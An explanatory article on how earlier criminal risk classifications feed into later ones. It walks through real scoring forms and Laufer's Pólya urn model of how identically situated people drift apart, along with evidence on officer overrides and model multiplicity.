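# Feedback Loops in Repeated Criminal Risk Scoring

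## How an earlier risk classification can affect a later one

Criminal risk scoring uses a person's record and circumstances to estimate how likely they are to offend, be arrested again or miss a court date. Courts, prisons, parole boards and probation services use these estimates, and often score the same person many times. Feedback occurs when an earlier result, or what officials did because of it, influences a later score of the same person. If that influence is strong, two people who looked alike at their first assessment can receive increasingly different scores for reasons that have little to do with any initial difference between them.

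*Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments* (Laufer, 2020) presents a simple mathematical model of this concern. Laufer objects that researchers usually test risk assessment methods on one assessment at a time, although later judicial decisions depend heavily on earlier ones. How serious the concern is depends first on how an earlier result could enter a later score at all, and the published scoring forms show much of this.

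### From score to decision

A risk tool is any fixed method for estimating how likely a person is to reoffend. Some are sheets on which a case worker adds up points, and others are machine-learning models fitted to past cases. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes risk tools as models that predict reoffending from quantifiable factors such as criminal history and age at first offence. Officials consult the results in decisions on bail, sentencing, parole and the management of prisoners.

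A risk tool produces a numerical score. Cut-offs turn the score into a classification, such as low or high risk, which officials then consider when making a decision. Parole in Texas follows this process. Under the Texas Board of Pardons and Paroles' *Parole Guidelines*, staff give each candidate up to 10 points for past record and up to 9 for conduct and circumstances in prison. A man with 4 to 6 points is classified as moderate risk, and a man with 7 to 9 as high risk. The board combines that classification with the severity of the offence to reach a guidelines score between 1, for the poorest prospects, and 7, for the best. For a man with an offence of moderate severity, going from 6 points to 7 lowers the guidelines score from 5 to 3. A parole panel then votes, and its members may depart from the guidelines.

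Prisons follow a similar series of steps to choose a custody level, usually minimum, medium, close or maximum. The level determines what kind of prison a person goes to and how closely staff watch them. The National Institute of Corrections, the US federal agency that advises prison systems, describes two ways to override the scored level in its guide *Objective Prison Classification*. Agency policy may bar whole categories of people from minimum security whatever their score, and trained staff may raise or lower an individual's level on their own judgment. The score therefore only loosely determines the custody level, and feedback that depends on that level will follow the score less closely than the points alone would suggest.

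### Who gets scored again, and how often

One criminal case can involve several risk assessments by different agencies. A court may use one tool to decide on release before trial and another at sentencing. The prison system scores the person within 30 days of arrival, according to the National Institute of Corrections, and again during the sentence. A parole board may then use its own form, and a supervising officer may use another after release. A new arrest starts the sequence again. Because the agencies share records, the result from one tool can influence a later score on another.

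Prisons reassess people on a fairly regular schedule. The National Institute of Corrections puts the first reassessment no later than 12 months after the initial classification, and some systems move it to six months for people on short sentences so that they have a chance to reach a lower level. The Oklahoma Department of Corrections reassesses people 120 days after they arrive at their first regular prison, then every year or when a change in security status calls for a review. California also reviews annually, according to the California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's *Operations Manual*. A person serving ten years on an annual schedule will have roughly ten reassessments before any parole board looks at the file. Some events can also lead to an earlier reassessment. Staff using the Texas Commission on Jail Standards (2019) reassessment form for county jails mark whether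 the reason is routine, disciplinary or something else.

How a reassessment can change a person's risk score depends on the items on the form. Corrections staff call items static if they can never fall, such as the number of past convictions. Dynamic items, such as recent misconduct, completed courses and gang membership, can move in either direction. Current age is also dynamic, and on most forms it lowers the score as the person gets older, even if they do nothing.

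Assessments differ in how much weight they give to fixed items and to recent conduct. The National Institute of Corrections recommends that reassessments in prison rest mainly on conduct over the previous 6 to 12 months, with less weight on the original offence, so that people can move to lower levels. Otherwise, it warns, people with good conduct stay at higher levels than safety requires. Fixed items count for more in PATTERN (the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), which the US federal prison system developed to estimate reoffending after release. On the version 1.3 points sheet from NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers, a man under 26 gets 35 points for his age on the general scale, and the longest criminal history adds 40. The available deductions total 22 points, so a young man with that history who earned all of them would still have 53, a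 medium classification two points short of high.

### When the earlier classification is an item on the form

The most direct way for one result to affect the next is for staff to enter it as a number. California does this when it reassesses people in prison. The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's *Instructions for Completing the CDC Form 840* describe the reclassification form as a cumulative record, and staff begin by finding the last score sheet. The arithmetic, set out in the department's *Computation of Score*, is:

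new score = prior score + net change for conduct + change in term points

The net change is negative for good conduct and positive for misconduct. Term points reflect the length of the sentence, and the total cannot go below 0 or above 999. Suppose two men come to a review with 50 and 30 points, having behaved identically over the past year, and each earns a net reduction of 4. They leave with 46 and 26, still 20 points apart, and will stay 20 points apart after every later review in which they behave alike, unless the lower score reaches 0. Under the California Code of Regulations, staff also carry the last score forward when someone is readmitted to prison.

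An item that rewards or penalises an earlier classification can enlarge the difference between people, whereas a carried-over score only preserves it. The item adds points to people whom officials have already placed in a higher category. Parole boards in two states use such an item. In the Nevada Board of Parole Commissioners' *Nevada Parole Recidivism Risk & Crime Severity Guidelines* (2023), a person in minimum or medium custody on the day of the hearing gets no points for custody level, while a person in close or maximum custody, or in disciplinary segregation, gets 2, the same number as for two or more prior felony convictions. The instructions require staff to note why someone is in close or maximum custody and list protective segregation as one possible reason, but they make no exception to the points. Someone whom the prison has isolated for their own safety can therefore score the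 same as someone it considers dangerous.

Texas parole staff likewise score current prison custody level, which the Texas Board of Pardons and Paroles (2025) still lists among the dynamic factors. The item may be useful because prison staff see people every day, and a custody level may reflect behaviour that a parole form would otherwise miss. But it may also reflect the original offence, the available beds or an old misjudgment, and some of the conduct behind it already adds points elsewhere on the form. In Nevada, a guilty finding in the past 12 months adds 2 points, and if the punishment is disciplinary segregation that is still running at the hearing, the same incident adds 2 more.

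Some large systems build an earlier risk classification into the next one, but this does not look like the norm. Nobody seems to have published a national count. The National Institute of Corrections lists current convictions, prior record, escape history, misconduct, age, education and employment as typical items for an initial prison classification, and for reassessment it stresses misconduct reports, programmes and work. Neither list includes an earlier custody level. None of PATTERN's 15 items is an earlier PATTERN result. The Texas county jail form opens with the severity of the current offence, serious past convictions and escapes, which staff score from the facts, not from the previous total. The National Institute of Corrections estimates that 17.5% of men and 9.9% of women in US prisons are in maximum or close custody, which gives some idea of how many people the custody items affect.

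### When the decision leaves a record

An earlier classification can affect a later one even if the later form doesn't include it, because a decision that followed from it can become part of the person's history. This is much more common than a form including the classification itself, because almost every risk tool uses criminal history. Laufer argues that using criminal history has a reinforcing effect, because once a court convicts someone of a felony, every later assessment in that person's life will use the conviction to raise the score.

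Convictions are a mixed example, since they depend mainly on what the person did and what prosecutors could prove. Other items record official decisions more purely. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk tool that many US courts use when deciding on release before trial, has nine factors:

- age at the current arrest
- whether the current charge is violent
- any other charge pending at the time
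- prior misdemeanour convictions
- prior felony convictions
- prior violent convictions
- missed court dates in the past two years
- older missed court dates
- any earlier sentence to incarceration

Two people with the same convictions can differ on the PSA's prior-incarceration factor solely because one judge chose jail and another chose probation. If a risk score contributed to the jail sentence, it also affects that factor in every later PSA the person receives.

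Prison and parole forms have similar items. Texas parole staff score prior incarcerations and past revocations of supervision. The Utah Department of Corrections' *Inmate Classification* (2024) includes prior institutional commitments in the custody assessment for men. In Nevada, a single revocation of probation or parole adds 2 points, even if it happened when the person was a juvenile. California adds two term points to a person's prison score for each year of their sentence, up to 50. If a court reduces a life sentence to four years, that change alone lowers the person's score by 42 points.

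Records of this kind affect scores for different lengths of time. The PSA counts missed court dates from the past two years separately from older ones. Nevada's item for misconduct in custody covers only the past 12 months, but its revocation item has no time limit, so a revocation at age 19 still adds points at age 50.

### When the decision changes the person, or what officials see

Detention, a higher security level and strict supervision also change people's circumstances, including some that risk forms score. Laufer gives the example of a parole officer who responds to a high score with a curfew. The curfew rules out certain jobs, the loss of work makes unlawful behaviour more likely, and by the next meeting the person really is a higher risk. Nevada adds a point for anyone who was not in steady full-time work, study or on disability for at least a year before the offence, and Texas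 also scores employment history. A man who loses his job while in jail awaiting trial can therefore receive a higher score in a later case. Laufer also cites an unemployment rate above 27% among formerly incarcerated people, though this figure alone does not show how much of the unemployment was caused by imprisonment.

A high classification can also lead to a lower score later, because it may bring drug treatment, a course or a patient supervising officer, and these may help the person. On the PATTERN sheet, a man who completes one qualifying programme loses 3 points on the general scale, and one who completes eleven or more loses 12. Whether high classifications raise or lower later scores overall has to be judged from evidence on harsher and milder treatment, and it is the least settled link in the chain.

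Closer supervision can raise a score even when conduct stays exactly the same, because officers who look harder find more. Nevada's misconduct item makes the effect easy to calculate, since one guilty finding in 12 months earns the full 2 points. Imagine two prisoners who each break a minor rule four times a year. In an ordinary unit staff catch one breach in ten, in a stricter unit three in ten, and every breach they catch ends in a guilty finding. The chance of at least one finding in the year is:

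- ordinary unit: 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%
- stricter unit: 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%

The calculation shows how two people who behave identically can have quite different chances of picking up the points, although the detection rates are invented and a strict regime may also prevent some breaches. The file records a guilty finding the same way whether the person misbehaved more or the staff watched more closely. The score alone cannot separate the two, which makes feedback hard to measure.

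### One incident report on the PATTERN sheet

The effect of a single record is clearest in a system that publishes its points. For example, on PATTERN's general scale, a 33-year-old man in federal prison would get 21 points for his age and 16 for a moderate criminal history, and lose 2 for his high school diploma. Suppose he also has no history of violence or escape, is in prison for a non-violent offence, keeps up his court-ordered payments, has completed no programmes and still needs drug treatment. These other factors leave his total at 35, within the low range of 6 to 39.

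Then an officer reports him for a serious infraction and a hearing finds him guilty. The report counts under three headings at once: 1 point as an incident of any kind, 1 as a serious incident, and 3 because he has now gone less than three months without an infraction. (A fourth item, the time since the last serious incident, is worth nothing on the men's sheet.)

| | Before the incident | 2 months after | 4 months after | 13 months after |
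|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, criminal history, education | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| All incident reports | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Serious incident reports | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Time without an infraction | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 35 | 40 | 39 | 37 |
| Classification | Low | Medium | Low | Low |

A score of 40 moves him into the medium risk category. PATTERN has a separate scale for violent reoffending, on which his score rises from 16 to 21 and stays low, but his overall classification is the higher of the two. The change affects, among other things, how he can use credits towards earlier release.

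His classification depends on the date of the reassessment as well as the incident. He is medium risk if staff score him two months after the incident, but low risk again by four months. The two points for the reports last longer, because that item counts guilty findings from the current imprisonment over ten years, but they don't change his classification once the infraction no longer counts as recent. A man who began with 38 points would still have 40 after a year without infractions, and would need to complete a programme or reach the next age band to return to low risk.

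In the federal tool, one serious incident in the past three months adds 10 points to a woman's general score, twice as many as to a man's. But 9 of those points disappear after a year without another, so the penalty is shorter for women than for men.

This is feedback only to the extent that an earlier classification or decision made the incident or the report more likely, for instance because staff had put the man in a harsher unit or under closer watch. If he did something serious that he would have done in any prison, the higher score reflects his own conduct. PATTERN also takes its figures for criminal history, escapes and past violence from the most recent BRAVO, the federal prison system's security assessment, so a factual mistake there would carry over into the PATTERN score until someone corrected it.

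### Patrol loops and retraining loops

Writers on algorithms use "feedback loop" for several processes that are easy to confuse. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 27 papers and sorted the loops by the part of the system that a decision changes. In their terms a decision can affect:

- who comes up for assessment (a sampling loop)
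- what the person is actually like (an individual loop)
- what the observable data show about the person (a feature loop)
- the outcome that someone later records and reuses (an outcome loop)
- the data from which developers train the next version of the model (an ML model loop)

Feedback on one person's scores mostly combines individual and feature loops. The lost job and any change in conduct are part of individual loops, while California's carried-over score, Nevada's custody points and the extra infractions found through close monitoring are part of feature loops. In a feature loop, the score is misleading because it rises while the person stays the same, and better measurement would help. Better measurement would not help in an individual loop, where the score may already be accurate. Pagan and colleagues point out that a person in such a loop can end up at a disadvantage purely because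 of an unlucky past event.

Patrol loops concern places and don't require anyone to score an individual. Police send officers to the districts with the most recorded crime, the officers record more crime there, and the new records justify sending them back. Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this in 2016 with drug-crime records from Oakland, California. They found that a predictive policing program would have concentrated patrols in districts that already dominated the police data, although survey estimates suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly. In 2018 Danielle Ensign and colleagues showed mathematically how such a system can keep returning officers to the same district regardless of the true crime rates. *Closing the Loop* (2023), a short version of a paper by Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, classifies the loop Ensign's team studied as an ML model loop, because the program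 learns only from crime that patrols have recorded. Patrol loops can still affect individual scores, since an arrest in a heavily patrolled district may lead to the conviction that raises a person's first score.

Retraining loops arise when developers update a model with data that its own decisions have filtered. A lender learns whether people repay only from those who received a loan. Similarly, a court that detains everyone with a high score never finds out which of them would have come back for trial, so a model retrained on its records will have little evidence about that group. This kind of loop changes how the tool scores everyone, whereas feedback on one person leaves the points fixed and changes that person's entries on the form. Feedback on one person can continue even if a state spreads its patrols evenly and never retrains a model, because a parole board that scores custody level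 would still add points for it.

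## The urn model: how identical people end up with different risk levels

Laufer's model shows how much people's risk levels can diverge when everyone starts with the same chance of a high-risk classification and each result affects the next. The model first appeared in *Compounding Injustice* (2019), a Princeton University undergraduate thesis, and the 2020 paper repeats it almost unchanged.

### The updating rule

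Every assessment in the model has one of two results, high or low, which count as 1 and 0. A person's risk level, p, is the probability that the next result will be high. After each assessment p moves part of the way towards the latest result:

new p = old p × (1 − decision weight) + latest result × decision weight

The decision weight shrinks as assessments accumulate. It is 1/3 for the first result, 1/4 for the second, 1/5 for the third and so on. Laufer's reason is that a new result should count for less when a person already has a long history. (The discussion in the paper implies a first weight of 1/2, but the formula starts at 1/3, and the rest of the derivation uses 1/3.)

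Everyone starts at p = 1/2. A high classification at the first assessment moves a person to

1/2 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 2/3

and a low one moves them to 1/3. Someone with a second high goes from 2/3 to 3/4, and with a third to 4/5.

The chance of those three highs in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. Without feedback, p would stay at 1/2 and the chance would be 1/8. Three lows in a row also become twice as likely. Half of all people therefore get the same result three times running, compared with a quarter if each assessment were an independent coin toss.

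### Why this is Pólya's urn

The mathematician George Pólya studied a simple random process as a model of, among other things, the spread of infectious disease. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) describes the original version, in which an urn starts with one ball of each of two colours. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with one extra ball of the same colour, and repeats this forever, so each draw makes that colour more likely to be drawn next time.

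Laufer shows that the risk model is the same process. Let blue balls stand for high classifications and red balls for low ones. Suppose the urn holds N balls, of which B are blue, so that the chance of drawing blue is B/N. Write X = 1 if the ball is blue and X = 0 if it is red. After the draw the urn holds N + 1 balls, and B + X of them are blue. The new chance of blue is

(B + X) / (N + 1) = B/N × N/(N + 1) + X × 1/(N + 1)

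The right-hand side is a weighted average of the old chance, B/N, and the latest draw, X, with weight 1/(N + 1) on the draw. Since the urn starts with two balls, successive draws have weights 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, the same as in the risk model.

A person's risk level is the share of blue balls, so after n assessments, h of them high, it is (1 + h)/(n + 2). Three highs in three assessments give 4/5, as before, and three highs in ten give 4/12, or 1/3.

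### Ten assessments

The shortcut uses only the number of highs, and the order in which they came makes no difference to the risk level. It makes no difference to the probability either. Take the three ways of getting two highs and one low:

- high, high, low: 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12
- high, low, high: 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12
- low, high, high: 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12

The denominators are always 2, 3 and 4, because the urn gains one ball per draw whatever its colour. Each numerator is the number of balls of the drawn colour in the urn just before that draw. The first high always has one blue ball available, the second high has two, and the first low has one red ball. A different order only rearranges the numerators. Pemantle proves the general case, and mathematicians call such a sequence exchangeable.

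For ten assessments with h highs, the numerators multiply to h! × (10 − h)!, where h! means 1 × 2 × … × h, and the denominators multiply to 11!. Dividing the first product by the second gives the probability of one order. There are 10!/(h! × (10 − h)!) possible orders. Multiplying the probability of one order by the number of orders gives 10!/11!, which is 1/11 for any h, so every count of highs from 0 to 10 is equally likely.

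| Highs in ten assessments | Risk level afterwards | Probability with feedback | Probability without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 25% | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 50% | 9.1% | 24.6% |
| 8 | 75% | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 92% | 9.1% | 0.1% |

The risk levels apply only with feedback, since without it everyone stays at 50%. Feedback raises the share of people with extreme records, meaning at most one high classification or at least nine, from 2% to 36%. Someone looking at those files would naturally suppose that the people with mostly high classifications had been different from the others from the start.

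### Where each person settles

Each new assessment has less weight than the one before, so a person's risk level settles towards a value called the long-run level. This value is random, by the main theorem about Pólya's urn, which Laufer takes from Pemantle. With one ball of each colour at the start and one added per draw, it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so a person is as likely to end up between 0 and 0.1 as between 0.5 and 0.6. Other decision weights give other distributions, some much narrower and some more extreme.

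The share of blue balls in the urn approaches a random limit, a fixed value that differs each time you start again. With a fair coin, the share of heads approaches 1/2 every time. Pemantle calls the urn's random limit the remarkable property of the process and notes that researchers in many fields have rediscovered it, with economists often calling it lock-in.

Much of the spread in risk levels appears early. After n assessments, their variance is n/(n + 2) of the value it would approach if assessments continued forever. This fraction is half after two assessments and five-sixths after ten. A person's risk level can still change after that. Someone with five highs and five lows has a risk level of 1/2, but their long-run level varies around that with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points.

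The order of a given set of results does not affect the final mix of balls, and Laufer is also right that early assessments can hold more weight than later ones. After ten results, a high at the first assessment and a high at the tenth have each added one blue ball. But the early ball was in the urn for nine more draws and made another blue ball more likely at each of them. If the first result had gone the other way, the person's expected long-run level would change by 1/3, compared with 1/12 for the tenth. An error or bad luck at the first assessment therefore has, on average, four times the effect on that level as the same thing at the tenth.

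### The average does not move

None of this pushes people's risk levels up overall. Take someone at p = 2/3. With probability 2/3 they get a high and move to 3/4, and with probability 1/3 they get a low and move to 1/2. Their expected new level is

2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

which is where they started. The same is true at any level and any decision weight, because the expected value of the next result is p itself, and a weighted average of p and p is p. Laufer proves this in the thesis, but the 2020 paper leaves it out. Probability theorists call a process with this property a martingale, and *A martingale approach for Pólya urn processes* (2020) uses it to prove that the share of each colour converges.

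If 1,200 people all begin at 1/2, then after one assessment 600 are at 2/3 and 600 are at 1/3. After two, 400 are at 3/4, 400 are at 1/2 and 400 are at 1/4. "Drift" in this model therefore means that people scatter in both directions, with the upward and downward moves balancing so that the average stays at 1/2.

A prison or probation service could not detect the process from its totals, because half of all classifications would be high in both the first year and the tenth. It would have to follow individuals to notice that the same people kept getting the same result.

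Laufer concludes in the thesis that, for similar reasons, two groups that start with different average risk levels keep the same difference in the basic model, but that a small bias at every assessment has a very different effect.

### How well the assumptions fit

Laufer describes the results as "purely theoretical" and not derived from observed processes. The thesis also includes court data from Philadelphia, but as separate evidence about sentencing, and nobody fitted the urn model to it. How well the model applies to real people depends on its assumptions, some of which matter much more than others.

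Allowing only two possible results is the least troublesome of the model's simplifications. Real tools usually have more. US prisons commonly use four custody levels, and RisCanvi, the tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, has three risk levels. An urn can hold balls of three or four colours, and if each draw adds only balls of its own colour, the share of each colour still settles at a random value, so people would scatter over several categories.

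Irregular gaps between assessments do not by themselves change the urn model's results, because the model depends on the number of draws and not the time between them. Laufer plots up to 100 evenly spaced assessments and concedes that no real person would have them. In practice, irregular gaps are common. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) reports that everyone in Catalan prisons should have a RisCanvi evaluation every six months, yet most records have longer gaps, and complete evaluations are reliably available only near the end of a sentence.

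The number of assessments is more of a problem because it may depend on the results. People with low classifications may leave the system and never be assessed again, while those with high ones stay under supervision and are assessed more. If everyone with a low first result left, the average risk level would be 2/3 among those who remained but still 1/2 across the whole original group. An agency that sees only its current caseload could then observe a rise in average risk that the basic model does not predict.

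The urn model does not include ageing. If everyone's level falls with age, as it would on most forms, the average no longer stays constant. If old results expire, their order also matters, because a high classification last year counts for more than one ten years ago. Laufer accepts this in a footnote, giving the example of recent missed court dates on the Public Safety Assessment, but argues that most tools mainly count totals, such as the number of past felonies.

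In theory, a steady pull back towards the middle could completely undo the scattering. Pemantle describes a variant by Bernard Friedman in which each draw adds some balls of the colour drawn and a smaller number of the other colour. Such a draw might represent a high classification that mostly raises the next score but also brings some useful treatment. In this urn, everyone's level eventually returns to 1/2, even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other.

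The approach to 1/2 can be very slow, however. The formula Pemantle gives for the difference between the two colours implies that, with 1,000 balls against one, halving a person's distance from 1/2 would take a number of assessments more than 150 digits long. With nine balls against one, a tenfold increase in the number of assessments reduces the typical distance by about 37%. Over the ten or twenty assessments a person might really have, only a strong pull would keep people close together.

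### One symbol for two probabilities

The most serious difficulty is that the meaning of p changes. Laufer introduces it as the probability of future criminality, then uses it as the probability of a high classification, and later describes its long-run value as a stable propensity for criminal activity. The mathematics applies only to the probability of a high classification. Whether people's conduct also changes depends on how the feedback works. If a man loses his job because of a curfew and turns to theft, he becomes more likely both to commit crimes and to receive a high classification. Extra points from a parole board for his custody level would raise only his chance of a high classification.

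A person's risk classification can differ widely from their actual chance of rearrest. Federal probation officers in the United States score people with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), a 15-item tool with four risk categories. For years they could move anyone with a sex offence conviction into the highest category, whatever the score. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, studied 11,502 people whom officers had moved there. Police rearrested 13.8% of them within two years, compared with 18.9% of everyone in the study. Closer supervision may have prevented some rearrests, but a model with a single p cannot represent any gap between classification and rearrest rate.

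So the urn is safest to use as a model of risk labels. It shows how people can come to have very different chances of being classified as high risk, but the claim that they also become more or less dangerous needs separate evidence.

### What the random draw stands for

The urn model needs a random draw at every assessment, because without one two identical people would never end up with different risk levels. Scoring a points sheet is not random. A man with 35 points on PATTERN, the federal prison system's tool, is low risk today and would be low risk tomorrow if staff filled in the same answers. In practice, then, the randomness has to come from another part of the process.

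Laufer's explanation is that a judge considers the score but still makes the decision. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's assumption that the assessment fully determines whether a person receives high-risk or low-risk treatment. In effect, the model treats the classification and the decision as the same thing. That simplification is acceptable if the decision is what affects the person's record. The question is then how much officials' decisions vary between people with the same score.

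They vary quite a lot near the cut-offs. In *Striking a Balance* (2023), Assamidanov and Powell studied people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. The state's tool gives a score from 1 to 10 and recommends standard supervision up to 5, high supervision from 6 to 8, and specialised supervision for 9 and 10. Officers may choose another level. Among 8,352 cases near a cut-off:

- officers followed the recommendation in 6,157 (74%)
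- they chose a stricter level in 1,254 (15%)
- they chose a more lenient level in 941 (11%)

Assamidanov and Powell assume that parolees are assigned to officers more or less at random, and that officers have different habits when they override the tool. If both are true, two men with the same score can get different supervision levels because of whose caseload they joined. Being assigned to an officer is then a close real-world equivalent of drawing a ball from the urn.

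Officers were evidently responding to something about the people they moved to a stricter level, though, so the outcome was not pure luck. These people had more past violent convictions than those for whom officers followed the tool (0.49 on average against 0.29) and had served longer in prison (2.5 years against 1.7). Even in these borderline cases, officers followed the tool's recommendation three times out of four, so the draw is much less even than the coin toss that starts the urn model.

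Overrides in the federal system are less frequent and far more one-sided. Cohen and colleagues examined 259,571 people under federal supervision and found that officers had overridden the PCRA for 10.6% of them. About half of these overrides followed a policy, mostly the one on sex offences, and the other half (5.1% of all cases) were at the officer's discretion. Only around 1% of the overrides moved a person to a lower risk level.

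The average risk level stays constant in the urn model because each draw matches the person's current risk level exactly, so their good luck and bad luck cancel out. If officials almost always depart upward from the score, their discretion raises the average as well as spreading people out. A model of federal supervision would need to add an extra blue ball to the urn occasionally.

Calling overrides chance would be unfair to officers if the overrides reflected real information that the tool lacks, but in a study of the PCRA, officers' categories predicted rearrest less well than the original ones. A common measure of accuracy is how often a person who is rearrested had a higher risk level than a person who is not, with 0.5 meaning no better than guessing. Among people with overrides, Cohen and colleagues found that this figure was 0.67 for the original categories and 0.56 for the officers'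 categories. For discretionary overrides alone, it fell from 0.67 to 0.63. Officers' most common reason was substance abuse, which the PCRA already scores. Stricter supervision could again explain some of the decline by preventing arrests, and two of the four researchers worked for the office that administers the federal courts, but their results agree with most of the earlier research they review.

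*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, compared bail judges' overrides with an algorithm's recommendations. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made override decisions no better than random. The judges all worked in one US city, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, and a small fraction of them beat the algorithm.

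The way officials receive a score can also change what they do with it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges saw a recommendation in some cases but not in others. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. A defendant's outcome could therefore depend on whether the case qualified for a recommendation, which is unrelated to the defendant's risk.

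Assessors may also disagree when rating the items, before there is a score to override. RisCanvi's 43 items include hostility, irresponsibility, impulsivity and poor coping with stress. Two psychologists could easily rate the same prisoner differently on any of these, and a difference of one or two items is enough to change the classification of someone near a cut-off.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

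Chance can enter even earlier, when an agency chooses its tool. Developers can often build many models that are about equally accurate but classify some people differently. A person's result then depends on which model the agency happened to adopt. Singh and Castillo used records from Catalonia's prisons to measure how often this happens.

The researchers started with 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. For each one, they worked out whether the person committed a crime within five years that sent them back to prison. This was hard because people sometimes return to prison for an offence that predates their earlier sentence. The researchers turned the legal rules into an algorithm and refined it until its results matched those of specialists at the Catalan justice department. They then used releases up to 2018 to build new models and kept the 1,881 people released in 2019 for testing, 29%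 of whom had gone back to prison.

The new models were points systems, like the forms that prison staff fill in by hand. Singh and Castillo required that an unfavourable answer never lower a person's score, so that progress in prison could never count against them. They searched for models with error rates within about one percentage point of the best they had found and with similar errors across age, sex and nationality groups. Ten searches produced a pool of 78 models.

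The models gave quite different points to the same items, but their predictions mostly matched. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for a randomly chosen person 91% of the time. Nearly 70% of people got the same prediction from all 78 models. Most of the remaining 30% or so had scores close to the threshold. For people in that 30%, two random models would disagree about three times in ten, compared with half the time for two coin tosses.

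The choice of model made no difference for most people, but it could decide the outcome for a substantial minority. That minority may well be larger elsewhere. Singh and Castillo note that earlier studies often found more disagreement between models, including with data from COMPAS, a well-known US tool. They suggest that their requirements may have ruled out some of the models whose results would have differed most. They also simplified the result to two categories, while RisCanvi has three.

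The choice of model has an important limitation as a source of randomness for the urn, however, because a prison system picks one model and uses it for years of assessments. A person who is unlucky in that choice is likely to be unlucky every time, so their results would look consistently high even without feedback. Singh and Castillo used only each person's last evaluation before release and did not study what happens over a series of evaluations.

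Singh and Castillo tested a way to remove the luck by giving each person the lowest score that any model in the pool produces. Someone then counts as likely to return to prison only if all 78 models agree. Among people who did not return, this rule wrongly classified 28% as likely to return, compared with 43% for a single model. But it also missed 31% of those who did return, up from 17%. RisCanvi missed 84% on the same test. Singh and Castillo defend the rule by analogy with the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant, and acknowledge the harm to public safety.

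A new draw occurs when an agency replaces or retrains its model. A person near the threshold might then go from low to high without having changed, or might complete a programme just as the new model stops counting it in their favour. Correcting a score may not remove its influence. Singh and Castillo cite press reports from Catalonia of cases where prison staff lowered a person's RisCanvi result and gave reasons, but prosecutors opposing parole quoted the original high score.

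## How the weight of each decision changes the outcome

In Laufer's basic urn, the first result has a weight of 1/3 and each later one counts for less. The spread of long-run levels depends heavily on these weights. If each decision counts for much less, people who start alike stay fairly close together, but if it counts for much more, most of them end up classified almost always as high risk or almost always as low risk. The outcome also depends on whether the weight shrinks over time and whether anything besides earlier results affects the next score.

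### Two weights in one formula

The word "weight" can easily mislead here, because the updating rule contains two of them. Laufer writes it as

new p = γ × old p + (1 − γ) × latest result

where γ is the weight on the old risk level. Take two people at 1/2, one of whom then gets a high classification and the other a low one. If γ is 0.9, they move to 0.55 and 0.45. If γ is 0.5, they move to 0.75 and 0.25. A large γ therefore steadies people's paths, and a small γ scatters them. The decision weight is the other number, 1 − γ, and a larger decision weight means more scattering.

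In Laufer's model, γ rises with each assessment, which limits the damage a late mistake can do. But the old level already includes the earlier results, so a high γ late in life also preserves the effects of the earliest ones.

### Light and heavy decisions compared

To vary the decision weight, Laufer keeps one ball of each colour at the start and changes k, the number of extra balls that go into the urn after each draw. (The mathematics works equally well with fractions of a ball.) Before the nth draw the urn holds 2 + (n − 1)k balls, so the nth result has a weight of

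k / (2 + nk) = 1 / (s + n), where s = 2/k

After n assessments, h of them high, the risk level is (s × starting level + h) / (s + n), so the starting level counts for as much as s assessments. That is 20 assessments when k = 0.1 and a fifth of one when k = 10.

Laufer compares these two values with the basic case of k = 1. The long-run levels follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. The theorem comes from Pemantle, and the height of the curve at level x is proportional to

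x^(a − 1) × (1 − x)^(b − 1)

Here a is the starting number of blue balls divided by k, and b is the same for red. With k = 0.1, a and b are both 10, and the curve is a hump around 1/2. With k = 1, both are 1, and the curve is flat. With k = 10, both are 0.1, and the curve is low in the middle and climbs steeply at both ends.

| | k = 0.1 | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the first result | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
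| Risk level after a first high | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Weight of the tenth result | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| First ten results all the same | 0.9% | 18% | 77% |
| Standard deviation of long-run levels | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Long-run level between 0.4 and 0.6 | 63% | 20% | 4% |
| Long-run level below 0.1 or above 0.9 | under 0.001% | 20% | 81% |

Laufer describes the light case as consistent, with everyone ending up near 0.5. This is broadly right, although about one person in 15 would still settle below 0.3 or above 0.7. In the heavy case, more than three-quarters of people would get the same result ten times in a row, compared with 0.2% without feedback.

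The standard deviations come from a short formula for the variance of the long-run levels:

starting level × (1 − starting level) / (s + 1)

*Pólya urn with memory kernel and asymptotic behaviours of autocorrelation function* (2021) gives it in a slightly different notation. The paper also shows that any two results for the same person have a correlation of 1/(s + 1), however far apart they are, so the first and twentieth classifications are as strongly correlated as the first and second. In this family of urns, the correlation equals the weight of the first result, which sets the size of the first step.

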